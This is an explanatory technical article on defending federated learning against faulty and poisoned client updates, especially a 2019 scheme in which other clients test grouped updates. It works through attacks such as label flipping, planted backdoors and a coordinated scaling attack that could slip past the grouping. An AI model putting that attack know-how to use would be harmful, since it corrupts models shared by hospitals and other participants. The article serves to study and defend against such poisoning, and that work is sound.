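# Cross-validation-based reweighting of client updates in federated learning

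## Why the server cannot judge an update by itself

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a shared global model. Some updates make that model worse because the client's data are faulty or the client is hostile, but the server usually has no data to test them on. Cross-validation-based reweighting defends against this by testing each update on other clients' data and giving updates that do badly less weight, or none.

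*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016), gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm. The group had phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, but that includes their passwords. Uses have since spread, and *FLTrust*, by Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), mentions Google's Gboard keyboard, credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank, and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

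### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model's parameters $w_t$, picks some clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ then trains on its own examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps that lower the model's error on them. The difference between the parameters it ends with and the $w_t$ it started from is its update, $\Delta_k$. The server collects the updates and computes

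$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the chosen clients. The fraction $n_k/n$ is the client's aggregation weight. Then the next round begins.

Take three clients and a single parameter that now stands at 2.00.

| Client | Examples | Aggregation weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.04 |
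| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 |

The last column adds up to +0.16, so the parameter moves to 2.16. The server repeats this sum for every parameter in a real model; one of the digit recognisers McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370. The aggregation weight depends on how much data a client has, not on the quality of the data.

Now suppose that client A sends −40 instead of +0.4. Its weighted contribution becomes −4.00, the sum becomes −3.88, and the parameter lands at −1.88. A holds only a tenth of the data but has determined the outcome almost alone. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server adds up updates with fixed non-zero weights, one client that knows the other updates can make the sum any value it likes. They add that the server could cancel the damage by setting that client's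 weight to zero, but the difficulty is that it would need a way to tell which client to cancel.

The size of an update is generally a poor guide to whether it is harmful. A server can easily spot a −40 among numbers smaller than one, and it can cap the size of updates. But Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few machines can still do significant harm by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect.

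### Faulty updates and poisoned ones

Many bad updates are accidental. Yin and colleagues list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable connections as causes. Bad data can also be responsible. A clinic that mislabels a batch of scans can follow every step of the protocol and still send an update that teaches the model the wrong thing. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), lists noisy labels among the hazards for hospitals.

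A poisoned update is one that a hostile client makes to damage or steer the global model. The client may train normally on corrupted data or write the update directly, and the server receives a list of numbers either way. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. In a label-flipping attack, the client trains on examples of one class labelled as another, so that the model confuses the two. A backdoor is behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only on certain inputs, while the model works normally on the rest. A model with a backdoor can therefore still have high main accuracy, which is the share of ordinary test inputs it classifies correctly.

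Computer scientists often use "Byzantine" for any participant that may send anything, whether because of a hardware fault or because it is hostile. The difference between faulty and hostile clients matters for a defence that relies on clients' own data. A clinic with mislabelled scans does not coordinate with other clinics, adapt to the defence, or deliberately lie when asked to assess another client's update.

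*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the research on attacks assumes conditions that favour the attacker. Many experiments fix the number of hostile clients in each round, whereas a real server draws its clients at random. If it draws ten out of 100, an attacker who wants at least four of its own clients in almost every round has to control about 70 of the 100. When Chen and colleagues reran well-known attacks under more realistic conditions, the results varied considerably with the dataset and from round to round, and several attacks either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. Attacks are therefore probably less successful in practice than the highest published rates suggest. However, the same study found a defence against poisoning in only three of the fourteen federated learning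 platforms it lists, and clients' data can be faulty even without an attacker.

### No test data, and sometimes no view of the updates

If the server had a large set of correctly labelled examples, it could easily judge each update by applying it to the global model, running the result on the examples and comparing the outputs with the labels. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, but observe that federated learning rules this out by design because the data stay with the clients. Inspecting the update itself is little help, because nobody can tell from a million changed parameters what the changed model will output for a photograph.

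The server operator can sometimes get test data elsewhere, but McMahan and colleagues recommend federated learning for tasks where the data on people's devices differ from data that are easy to obtain. People do not write chat messages in the style of Wikipedia, and the photos on their phones are probably unlike the ones they post on Flickr. A test set made from public sources would then measure performance on the wrong kind of data, and a good update could fail on it.

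Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. Designers use it because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from an update. It also makes most defences harder to run, since comparing and sorting numbers is slow under encryption, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. Five of the nine industrial platforms listed by Chen and colleagues do not offer secure aggregation, so on those the server can see each client's update.

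### Comparing the updates with one another

A server without data can still look for outliers among the updates. The simplest way is to replace the average with a statistic that extreme values cannot shift far. With the coordinate-wise median, the server uses the middle of the clients' values for each parameter. In the example above, A, B and C sent −40, +0.2 and +0.1. The median is +0.1, and the parameter moves to 2.10, close to the 2.16 that an honest A would have produced. The trimmed mean discards the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With three clients and $k = 1$, only the middle value remains, so the result is again +0.1.

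Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole updates instead of single parameters. Suppose there are $N$ clients, of which at most $f$ are hostile. For each update $\Delta_i$ the server finds the $N - f - 2$ other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } N-f-2} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

The server uses the update with the lowest score for the whole round and drops the others. The score counts only the distances to an update's near neighbours. If it counted the distances to all the updates, a group of hostile clients could send some very remote ones to pull the centre of the whole set towards them, then have another client send an update at the new centre, which would be selected. The proof that Krum works requires $N > 2f + 2$, so tolerating a single hostile client takes at least five clients.

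These rules come with real guarantees. Yin and colleagues consider $m$ clients with $b$ examples each, a fraction $\alpha$ of them hostile. For well-behaved (strongly convex) losses they show that no method can push the error in the learned parameters below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{b}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{bm}}$$

and that the trimmed mean gets there, up to logarithmic factors. The right-hand term shrinks as more clients join. The left-hand one does not: if a fixed share of the clients is hostile, only more data per client reduces the harm.

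However, the proofs assume that all honest clients draw their data from one distribution. Such data are called IID ("independent and identically distributed"). Each client's data are then a small random sample of the whole, so honest updates resemble each other and an update that stands apart is suspect. With non-IID data, clients hold different mixtures, for example only some of the classes. McMahan and colleagues treat this as the normal condition of federated learning, because the data on a phone reflect one person's habits.

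Suppose that a parameter matters only for recognising the digit 7 and that only client C has any sevens. A and B send 0 for this parameter and C sends +0.5, so the median is 0. It will be 0 in the next round too, and the model will not learn this part of recognising a seven, although C is honest and holds 60% of the data. The spread among honest updates also makes a hostile update harder to detect. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) built attacks for non-IID data that got past the defences of the time and considerably reduced the model's performance. They proposed bucketing, which averages the updates in small random groups before a rule such as Krum compares them, and it helped considerably in their experiments.

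*FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) still says the main weakness of Krum and the median is that they rely on honest updates lying close together. In their survey, Raj P V and colleagues list telling poisoning apart from honest differences between clients as an open problem. They also criticise most studies for testing only one non-IID division of the data, usually a simple one in which clients hold different classes of images. The same defence can behave very differently when the division changes, so a good result on one division is weaker evidence than it looks.

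An attacker who knows the rule can also design an attack against it. Cao and colleagues report that an attack designed for Krum raised the error rate of a digit recogniser trained with Krum from 0.10 to 0.90, the same as random guessing among ten digits.

### Giving the server some data of its own

Cao and colleagues blame such failures on the lack of any fixed point of trust: if every client might be hostile, a comparison among clients has nothing to rest on. In FLTrust the server operator supplies one, a "root dataset" of perhaps 100 clean examples that people have collected and labelled by hand. In every round the server trains on it just as a client would and obtains an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. It then computes the cosine $c_i$ of the angle between each client's update and $\Delta_0$, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.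 The client's trust score is

$$TS_i = \max(0, c_i)$$

and the server combines the updates as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i \, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i$$

The fraction inside the sum rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge one. If three clients have cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.9, their aggregation weights are about 0.62, 0.38 and 0. The server checks whether each client's update would move the model in roughly the direction that the root data indicate, but it never runs a client's model on those data.

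This works well where it can be used. On handwritten digits, the error rate stayed at 0.04 under every attack that Cao and colleagues tried, even when 60% of the clients were hostile, colluded and tailored their updates to FLTrust. Plain federated averaging does no better even without an attacker. The trimmed mean has no guarantee once half the clients are hostile.

The 100 examples can be hard to get. For digits, the operator can hire people to label some, and Google has had its own employees type on Gboard. But an operator that runs a server for a group of hospitals and has no patients of its own has no obvious source. The examples also have to resemble the clients' data. The mathematical guarantee for FLTrust assumes that the root dataset and the clients' data come from the same distribution, and in the experiments the method held up as long as the two did not differ too much. To check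 that, the operator would have to know what the clients' data look like, which federated learning prevents. Wang and colleagues object that requiring clean extra data conflicts with the premise of federated learning, and Raj P V and colleagues agree that the requirement is often impractical.

### What cross-validation contributes

The data needed for a proper test are on the other clients. Cross-validation is the standard statistical procedure for testing with data that one would also like to train on. A model's score on its own training examples overstates its performance, because the model may have memorised them. An analyst therefore splits the data into, say, five equal parts, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. With 1,000 examples, each model trains on 800 and is tested on 200 it has not seen. The average of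 the five scores estimates how well the method will do on new data.

In federated learning, the data are already split among clients, so an update trained on client A's data can be tested on the data of B and C. Zhao and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as client-side cross-validation, with the server adjusting the aggregation weights according to the results. The method borrows the principle that a model should be tested on data it was not trained on, but follows it only loosely. After the first few rounds, the global model to which A adds its update has already learned from B and C, so only A's latest change was made without their data.

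Other parts of the procedure do not carry over. The analyst wants one average score for a method, while the server has to judge each update. The analyst shuffles the examples before splitting them so that the five parts are alike, but nobody has shuffled the clients' data. The analyst also computes all five scores, whereas the server has to get them from clients, any of which may be hostile.

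## The 2019 scheme: how clients' test reports become weights

In the scheme by Zhao and colleagues, the server assigns the tests, and each client's result becomes a yes or a no. In every round, the server mixes the updates into groups and sends the average of each group to a few other clients for testing. It gives a group less weight if those clients find fault with the average. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2021.

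### What the scheme takes for granted

The scheme needs an honest server because the server reads every update, assigns updates to clients for testing, counts the reports and sets the weights. Zhao and colleagues rule out secure aggregation because it would hide individual updates from the server, which then could not identify who sent a bad one.

The 2019 scheme treats the clients as untrusted. An attacker may control several clients or create fake ones (sybils), and may lie when the server asks it to test another client's update.

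The scheme needs enough of the other clients to be honest and to have enough labelled examples to run a test. Zhao and colleagues argue that this holds in two settings. When a few institutions cooperate, such as hospitals training a diagnostic model, each has varied data of its own, so a few evaluators per test are enough. When the clients are phones, each has little data, but there are many of them. The second argument is weaker because a phone with too few examples to train a good model may also have too few to evaluate one. The scheme counts the phones' separate results and never pools their examples into one larger test.

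The global model must also be fairly good, because evaluators compare group models with it. In the first rounds it gets most things wrong, so a group model that does no worse could still be bad. Zhao and colleagues started most of their experiments with the global model at 90% main accuracy, having found that a backdoor planted earlier soon fades anyway.

### From updates to group models

Suppose that $K$ clients send updates in a round. The server shuffles the updates at random and splits them into $d$ groups of $u = K/d$. For each group $G_i$ it computes the average update

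$$g_i = \frac{1}{u} \sum_{k \in G_i} \Delta_k$$

and adds it to the current global model. The result, $w_t + g_i$, is a group model (the paper's word is "sub-model"), and any client can run it on its own examples. The server sends each group model to $e$ evaluators, and never picks a client whose own update is in the group.

In one configuration that Zhao and colleagues describe, 50 clients train in a round and the server forms ten groups of five. Three evaluators test each group model, for a total of 30 tests. If each evaluator tests three group models, ten clients can do all the testing. Testing the 50 updates individually would take 150 tests.

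Grouping also hinders an attacker who inflates its update. Suppose the attacker wants to move one parameter of the global model by 0.4. The server will average its update with 49 others, so the attacker sends 0.4 × 50 = 20. In a group of five, however, an update of 20 moves the parameter by 4, ten times as far as the attacker wanted. A group model distorted that badly tends to fail on ordinary inputs too, and evaluators notice. If the attacker scales for the group instead and sends 2, the group model behaves as planned, but the parameter in the global model moves by only 0.04.

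The disadvantage is that a bad test result points to five clients, of whom four may be honest. If five of the 50 clients are hostile, a random shuffle spreads them over about four of the ten groups, which also contain about 16 honest clients. A server that discarded every poisoned group would lose 16 good updates in order to stop five bad ones. The shuffle is new in each round, so different honest clients are affected each time, but each would still share a group with a hostile client in about 36% of its rounds.

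Zhang, Shu and Jia (2022), in *Optimized Client-side Detection of Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated learning*, borrow from group testing, a method first used to find a few infected people by testing pooled blood samples. Their algorithm, COMP, clears every item that has been in at least one clean pool. This helps only if items appear in several pools, but the 2019 shuffle puts each update in just one group per round. It therefore cannot clear the other four updates in a group that contains a bad one. Zhang and colleagues report that their version still works against backdoors when 20% of clients are hostile on a dataset of small colour photographs, and 25% on a dataset of handwritten digits.

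### What an evaluator reports

For each class in its own data, an evaluator compares the group model's accuracy with that of the current global model. It then sends the server a yes or no for each class, indicating whether the group model did much worse, but doesn't send the accuracies.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class makes a narrow attack visible. For example, suppose a digit recogniser gets 93% of every digit right, and a poisoned group model gets only 63% of the 1s right but is otherwise unchanged. If the ten digits are equally common, the poisoned model's overall accuracy is 90%. An evaluator could easily attribute the three-point drop in overall accuracy to chance, but could hardly do the same for a 30-point drop on the 1s.

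A yes or no has three advantages over the raw score. Accuracies from different clients are not comparable, because the same model will score lower at a clinic with blurred scans than at one with sharp scans. Comparing two models on the same scans removes most of that difference. A raw score would also give a dishonest evaluator more influence. If two evaluators measure 93% and a third falsely reports 0%, the average drops to 62%, whereas a false yes counts no more than any other report. The yes or no also reveals less about the evaluator's data.

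On the other hand, it discards information. An evaluator that finds a fall of 80 points sends the same signal as one whose result barely crosses the threshold. Results near the threshold are also unreliable, because an accuracy of about 90% measured on 100 images has a standard error of three percentage points.

### How reports become a weight

Let $r$ be the number of evaluators who report a group model. Zhao and colleagues convert $r$ into a coefficient $c$ between 0 and 1, by which the server multiplies the group's contribution. They write it as a polynomial in $r$, which simplifies to

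$$c = \max\!\left(v\left[1 - \frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right],\; 0\right)$$

The scheme sets $v$, the coefficient after a single report, to 0.5. It does not exclude a group at the first report, because the evaluator may be wrong and the group may still have something to contribute. The value 0.5 comes from a trial in which a coefficient of 0.75 left the attack working and 0.5 largely stopped it.

The table gives the coefficient for ten evaluators and for three.

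| Adverse reports $r$ | $c$ with $e = 10$ | $c$ with $e = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.219 | – |
| 5 or more | 0 | – |

The curve starts at $v$ for one report and reaches zero when $r = e/2$, that is, when half the evaluators object. With ten evaluators, the first report halves the group's weight and the second barely lowers it further, even though two independent reports are far better evidence than one. A single mistaken or dishonest evaluator can therefore greatly reduce an honest group's weight, whether the server has appointed three evaluators or ten.

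The table omits $r = 0$ because the formula gives the wrong weight there. A group that nobody reports should keep its full weight of 1, but with ten evaluators the formula gives it 0.469, less than a group with one report. With three evaluators, as in the configuration described above, the weight is zero, so the server would discard every unreported group and build the global model only from groups with exactly one report. Nobody can have intended that, so the formula must apply only when $r \geq 1$, with a separate rule that gives unreported groups a weight of 1.

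The formula also breaks down at $e = 2$, where the denominator is zero. This case matters because Zhao and colleagues use two evaluators per class in their example of how to allocate tests. The curve is supposed to fall from $v$ at $r = 1$ to zero at $r = e/2$, but with two evaluators those are the same point. The obvious repair is to use 0.5 for one report and 0 for two, which are also the formula's limits as $e$ approaches 2.

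### Putting the groups together

The server forms the new global model with

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\, g_i$$

This assumes that the terms of the sum are updates. The printed equation uses $w$ instead of $g$, and $w$ could also mean whole group models, which would have very different consequences.

If the terms are updates and nobody reports anything, the result is the plain average of all $K$ updates. Each client has an aggregation weight of $1/K$ regardless of dataset size, unlike in federated averaging. With 50 clients, that weight is 0.02. One report against a group of five reduces each member's weight to 0.01, and with three evaluators a second report reduces it to zero.

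The server divides by $d$, the number of groups, rather than by the sum of the coefficients. Suppose a parameter is 2.00, the updates from nine honest groups would each raise it by 0.1, and the update from a poisoned tenth group would raise it by 4. The table shows where the parameter ends up under each rule. For whole models, the server drops the leading $w_t$, because adding complete models to the old one would roughly double every parameter in every round.

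| Reports against the tenth group | Its coefficient | Updates, divided by $d$ | Updates, divided by total weight | Whole models, divided by $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.31 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.09 | 2.10 | 1.89 |

With updates, dividing by $d$ only shortens the step a little. If the nine honest groups agree on 0.10, the parameter moves by 0.09, as if the rejected group had sent an update of zero. This is arguably better than dividing by the sum of the coefficients. If every group drew one report, all the coefficients would be 0.5, and dividing by their sum would cancel the penalty, while dividing by $d$ would halve the step. If the evaluators rejected every group, dividing by $d$ would leave the global model unchanged, but dividing by the sum would mean dividing zero by zero.

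With whole models, the parameter in the last row falls to 1.89 even though all nine honest groups would raise it. The weights add up to 9 but the server divides by 10, so it multiplies every parameter by 0.9, and does so again in the next round if it rejects another group.

A little of this shrinking can help. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) deliberately let the weights sum to less than 1 in *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks*. On a standard set of small photographs, divided evenly among the clients, a simple network's accuracy rose from 65.5% with a sum of 1 to 69.8% with a sum of 0.9. A larger network gained about one point. Many neural networks behave much the same when all their parameters shrink by the same factor, and networks with smaller parameters often do better on new inputs.

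But Li and colleagues found that a small fixed sum hurts late in training, because the clients' updates get smaller as the model settles while the pull towards zero does not. They therefore choose a new sum each round, using a dataset on the server. *FedLWS* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not require such a dataset. It calculates a shrinking factor for each layer of the network, and shrinks more when the clients' updates disagree more. Under the whole-model reading of the 2019 equation, the factor would depend on how many groups the evaluators had rejected. With five hostile clients among 50 and perfect detection, it would be about 0.6, whereas the lowest value that Li and colleagues report for these networks is 0.9.

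The equation starts from $w_t$, which makes sense only if the server adds changes to it, so Zhao and colleagues almost certainly meant updates. Implementing the printed symbols literally would make the model's parameters grow out of control.

### When clients hold different classes

With non-IID data, a client that has only images of the digits 7 and 8 cannot test whether a group model still recognises a 1. Zhao and colleagues keep the weighting but change how the server picks evaluators. At the start of each round, every client sends the server a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each class it has enough examples of (for example, more than 100 images of cars). Clients repeat this every round because their data may have changed.

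The server then looks for $e$ evaluators for each class of each group model. To save downloads, it uses each client for as many classes as that client can cover. In the example with $e = 2$, four clients test a group model, two for each class. The first client has images of the digits 1, 3 and 4 and tests the model on all three, so the server needs only one more client for the digit 1.

A rare class can limit the number of group models. If $m$ clients hold the rarest class and each tests at most $e$ group models, they can carry out at most $me$ tests. Each group model needs $e$ tests for that class, so these clients can fully test at most $m$ group models, and the server sets $d$ to $m$.

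This leaves no spare tests in the earlier configuration. Suppose each of the 50 clients holds two of the ten digits, so that a digit has ten holders on average. A group model needs three evaluators for each digit, and each evaluator covers two digits, so it needs 15 evaluators, compared with three for IID data. Ten group models need 150 tests, which is exactly what 50 clients can supply by doing three each. In practice, some digit will usually have fewer than ten holders by chance. If the rarest has five, the server forms five groups of ten, which dilutes a poisoned update further and makes nine other clients share its penalty. If only one client holds a digit, all the updates go into a single group. Clients may not test a group that contains their own update, so nobody tests that digit.

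The server also cannot check what clients declare, so a hostile client can claim to have every class and appear on every list from which the server picks evaluators, including the short ones.

The count $r$ raises another problem. In the IID version, $e$ is the number of evaluators for a group model, but here it is the number for each class, and the whole group model may have many more. The penalty still uses $e$, so if $e = 3$ and a group model has 15 evaluators, a literal reading lets two reports cancel the group. If an honest evaluator wrongly reports a good group model 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of two or more false reports is 0.7% with three evaluators. With 15 it is 17%, so the server would discard about one good group in six. The server could keep a separate count for each class, but it would then need a rule for combining the ten counts into one weight.

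### Noise to hide the clients in a group

Sending out group models creates a privacy risk that ordinary federated learning does not have. An evaluator already has the global model $w_t$ and can subtract it from the group model to get the average update of only five clients. An attacker might use this average to infer whether a particular client took part, or to learn something about that client's data. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the server add random noise to each group model before sending it out.

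They take the method from Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, who wanted to hide a client's entire participation and not just single examples. The standard for such hiding is differential privacy. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of clients that differ only in that one of them contains an extra client. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $R$ of possible results,

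$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le \exp(\varepsilon)\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the results look nearly the same whether or not the client took part. At $\varepsilon = 1$, its participation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) rates values up to 1 as strong protection and values up to 10 as reasonable. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data, uses the same limits and calls the guarantee on its own "vacuous" above 10.

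Applied to a group of $u$ updates, the method is

$$\tilde g_i = \frac{1}{u}\left(\sum_{k \in G_i} \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1, \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / S)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2)\right)$$

The fraction shortens any update longer than $S$ to length $S$, so no client can change the sum by more than $S$. With $S = 15$, an update of length 30 shrinks by half and one of length 10 is unchanged. The server then adds to each parameter a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma S$, ideally large enough to hide any one client's contribution.

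Each update is in only one group, so releasing all ten noisy group models causes no more privacy loss than releasing one. The server also adds noise to the new global model and publishes it, which uses every update a second time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this doubles the privacy loss of a round, and propose tracking the total with an existing accounting method.

Hiding one client is much easier when there are many clients. Geyer and colleagues trained digit recognisers at $\varepsilon = 8$. Accuracy was 96% with 10,000 clients, close to the 97% they got without noise, and 92% with 1,000. With 100 clients it was 78%, because they used up the privacy allowance after 11 rounds and had to stop. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), McMahan, Ramage and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on data from 763,430 users, with about 5,000 in each round,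 and reached $\varepsilon = 4.6$ with almost no loss of accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues adopt the clipping bound of 15 from that language model and report that noise with a variance below 0.003 barely affects the accuracy of the group models. They don't state $\varepsilon$, but one can estimate it. In the language model, one user could shift the average of 5,000 updates by at most 15/5,000 = 0.003, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. In a group of five, one client can shift the average by up to 15/5 = 3, while a variance of 0.003 means a standard deviation of 0.055, about 1/55 of that shift. The resulting $\varepsilon$ is above 1,000. If 0.003 stands for $\sigma^2$ in the formula above, there is more noise, but $\varepsilon$ is still above 200.

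More noise would not solve the problem, because the evaluators would then be testing little besides noise. To match a contribution of 3, the server would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each of the digit recogniser's roughly 1.7 million parameters. The combined noise would have a length of about 3,900, while the group's real update has a length of at most 15.

Larger groups would improve privacy, but they would also dilute the poisoned update in the average and make it harder to detect, a trade-off that Zhao and colleagues recognise. Clipping limits the damage an inflated update can do, but it also removes some of the distortion that would have helped evaluators recognise the update.

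An $\varepsilon$ this large does not prove that an evaluator could recover anything about a client from a noisy group model. Differential privacy covers the worst case, here an update of the full length of 15, and many real updates may be much shorter. But at that size the formula no longer provides assurance of privacy, and *How to DP-fy ML* recommends getting it in other ways, such as attacking the model oneself and measuring how much leaks.

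## Tests of the 2019 scheme, and what lying evaluators can do

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of their scheme on three standard datasets. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. KDDCup has 494,020 records of network connections in 23 classes, one for normal traffic and the rest for kinds of intrusion. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cars and birds. For the IID experiments, they divided the examples among the clients at random. For the non-IID experiments, they split the data into single-class portions and gave each client two.

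On MNIST, the hostile clients labelled every 1 as a 5, and on KDDCup they labelled 2% of the records "Normal". On CIFAR-10, they planted a backdoor by giving the label "bird" to cars with racing stripes, green cars, and cars in front of a striped wall. In both kinds of attack, they also multiplied their updates before sending them.

### What gives a poisoned group away

Any evaluator with images of 1s can detect the MNIST attack, because the attacked model misclassifies them. The backdoor is harder to detect, since the backdoored model still recognises ordinary cars and few clients have images of green cars to test it on. Evaluators notice only a side effect, which is that main accuracy drops when an update scaled up for averaging over the whole round is averaged in a small group instead.

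Zhao and colleagues took one poisoned update with a multiplier of ten and averaged it with one to nine honest updates, whose main accuracy was about 93%. The group model did well on both ordinary images and the attacker's images only when the group had ten members, matching the multiplier. In smaller groups, the main accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when they put several poisoned updates into one group, because the multiplied updates added up.

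The result supports the claim that grouping hinders a single attacker who inflates its update, but several clients can split the inflation among themselves. Suppose that 100 clients train in a round, ten of them hostile, and that the server forms ten groups of ten. The attacker wants to replace the global model $w_t$ with a backdoored model $X$. A single client would have to send $100(X - w_t)$, which makes its group's average about ten times too large. Ten clients can each send $10(X - w_t)$ instead. A group with exactly one of them then has an average of $X - w_t$ plus some honest training, so its group model is the backdoored model at the right size, the case in which the main accuracy stayed high.

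If each of the ten hostile clients landed in a different group, the global model would move to $X$ in one round. With a random shuffle, about 41% of the groups contain exactly one hostile client. Even if the evaluators reject every group with two or more, the global model moves about 41% of the way to $X$ in the first round, 65% after two rounds and 79% after three. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact group size. A multiplier of five would work about as well, because groups with two hostile clients would then pass too. The experiments with several hostile clients did not test this kind of attack, or any other in which the attacker adapts its updates to the grouping.

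Zhao and colleagues also left out pixel-pattern triggers, where the attacker stamps a small mark on an image and the model responds to it. They argue that this attack is impractical because the attacker would have to alter honest clients' inputs after training. That is true if the victim supplies the inputs, but an attacker can sometimes supply the trigger without touching an honest client's data. For example, a spammer writes the messages that a spam filter classifies, and anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

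### The penalty and the noise

Zhao and colleagues set $v$, the coefficient after one adverse report, to 0.5 based on a trial with ten groups, one of which carried the whole backdoor attack. At that value, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on about 15% of the backdoor images. After two reports, it did so on about 10%.

If two groups each carry the whole attack and each is reported once, their contributions are halved but still add up to one full-strength attack. The attack still worked at a coefficient of 0.75, and ten coordinated clients would pass three quarters of the distance in their third round, which suggests that the shared attack is dangerous.

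The paper infers that privacy noise with a variance below 0.003 does not affect detection, because it barely changed the accuracy of the group models. Counting how often evaluators still report a poisoned group after clipping and noise would have been a more direct test.

The 2019 paper also does not report how often honest evaluators raise false alarms, which matters because a single false alarm halves a group's weight. It compares the scheme with earlier defences using a checklist of the conditions each can handle, but does not test them against each other in experiments.

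### What the tests cost

The main overhead is sending out the group models. Zhao and colleagues calculate it for the configuration described earlier, in which 50 clients train in a round and testing the ten group models takes 30 downloads. These downloads total 110 MB per round for a 3.67 MB photograph classifier and 190 MB for the 6.34 MB digit recogniser. An ordinary round takes 100 transfers, because each of the 50 clients downloads the global model and uploads an update, so the tests increase the number of transfers by 30%.

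The smaller figure may be too low. The photograph classifier has about 2.7 million parameters, which at the usual four bytes each would take 10.8 MB and raise the total to 324 MB. The number of downloads is also based on IID data. When each client holds only two of the ten digits, ten group models need 150 tests, as worked out above. For the digit recogniser, those tests require 951 MB of downloads, more than the 634 MB for the round itself.

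Running a model on test images takes much less computation than training it, so the extra work for evaluators is modest. But the tests add a stage to every round, and the server cannot finish the round until the slowest evaluator has downloaded its models and replied.

### Silence about poisoned groups

The scheme depends on truthful reports, but a hostile evaluator can lie by failing to report a poisoned group or by accusing a clean one. Zhao and colleagues analyse only the first kind of lie, by calculation. None of their experiments includes evaluators who lie.

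Let $H$ of the $K$ clients in a round be hostile. The probability that a group of $u$ contains at least one hostile client and that exactly $t$ of its $e$ evaluators are hostile too is

$$P(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{u} \frac{\binom{H}{i}\binom{K-H}{u-i}}{\binom{K}{u}} \times \frac{\binom{H-i}{t}\binom{K-H-u+i}{e-t}}{\binom{K-u}{e}}$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$. The first fraction is the chance that the group contains $i$ hostile clients. The second is the chance that $t$ of the evaluators are hostile when the server draws them at random from the clients outside the group.

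The paper's example has 100 clients, ten of them hostile, and three evaluators for each group. It gives a probability of 0.12 that a group has one poisoned update and one hostile evaluator, and 0.0003 that it has one poisoned update and three hostile evaluators. With groups of ten, the chance of exactly one hostile client in the group is 0.408. That leaves 90 possible evaluators, nine of them hostile. Of the 117,480 ways to choose three, 84 contain only hostile clients, a chance of 0.0007. Multiplying by 0.408 gives 0.0003, which matches the paper. Another 29,160 contain exactly one hostile client, a chance of 0.248, and multiplying by 0.408 gives 0.10 instead of the paper's 0.12. The complete formula, which also counts groups with two or more hostile clients, gives 0.16 and 0.0004.

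The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because one silent evaluator cannot save a poisoned group. The other two report it, and two reports from three evaluators reduce the group's weight to zero. The table shows what lying achieves if honest evaluators always judge correctly. The poisoned group in the table has one hostile member.

| Hostile evaluators out of 3 | Chance for a poisoned group | Its weight | Chance for a clean group | Its weight |
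|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 0 | 69.9% | 1 |
| 1 | 24.8% | 0 | 26.9% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 3.1% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07% | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |

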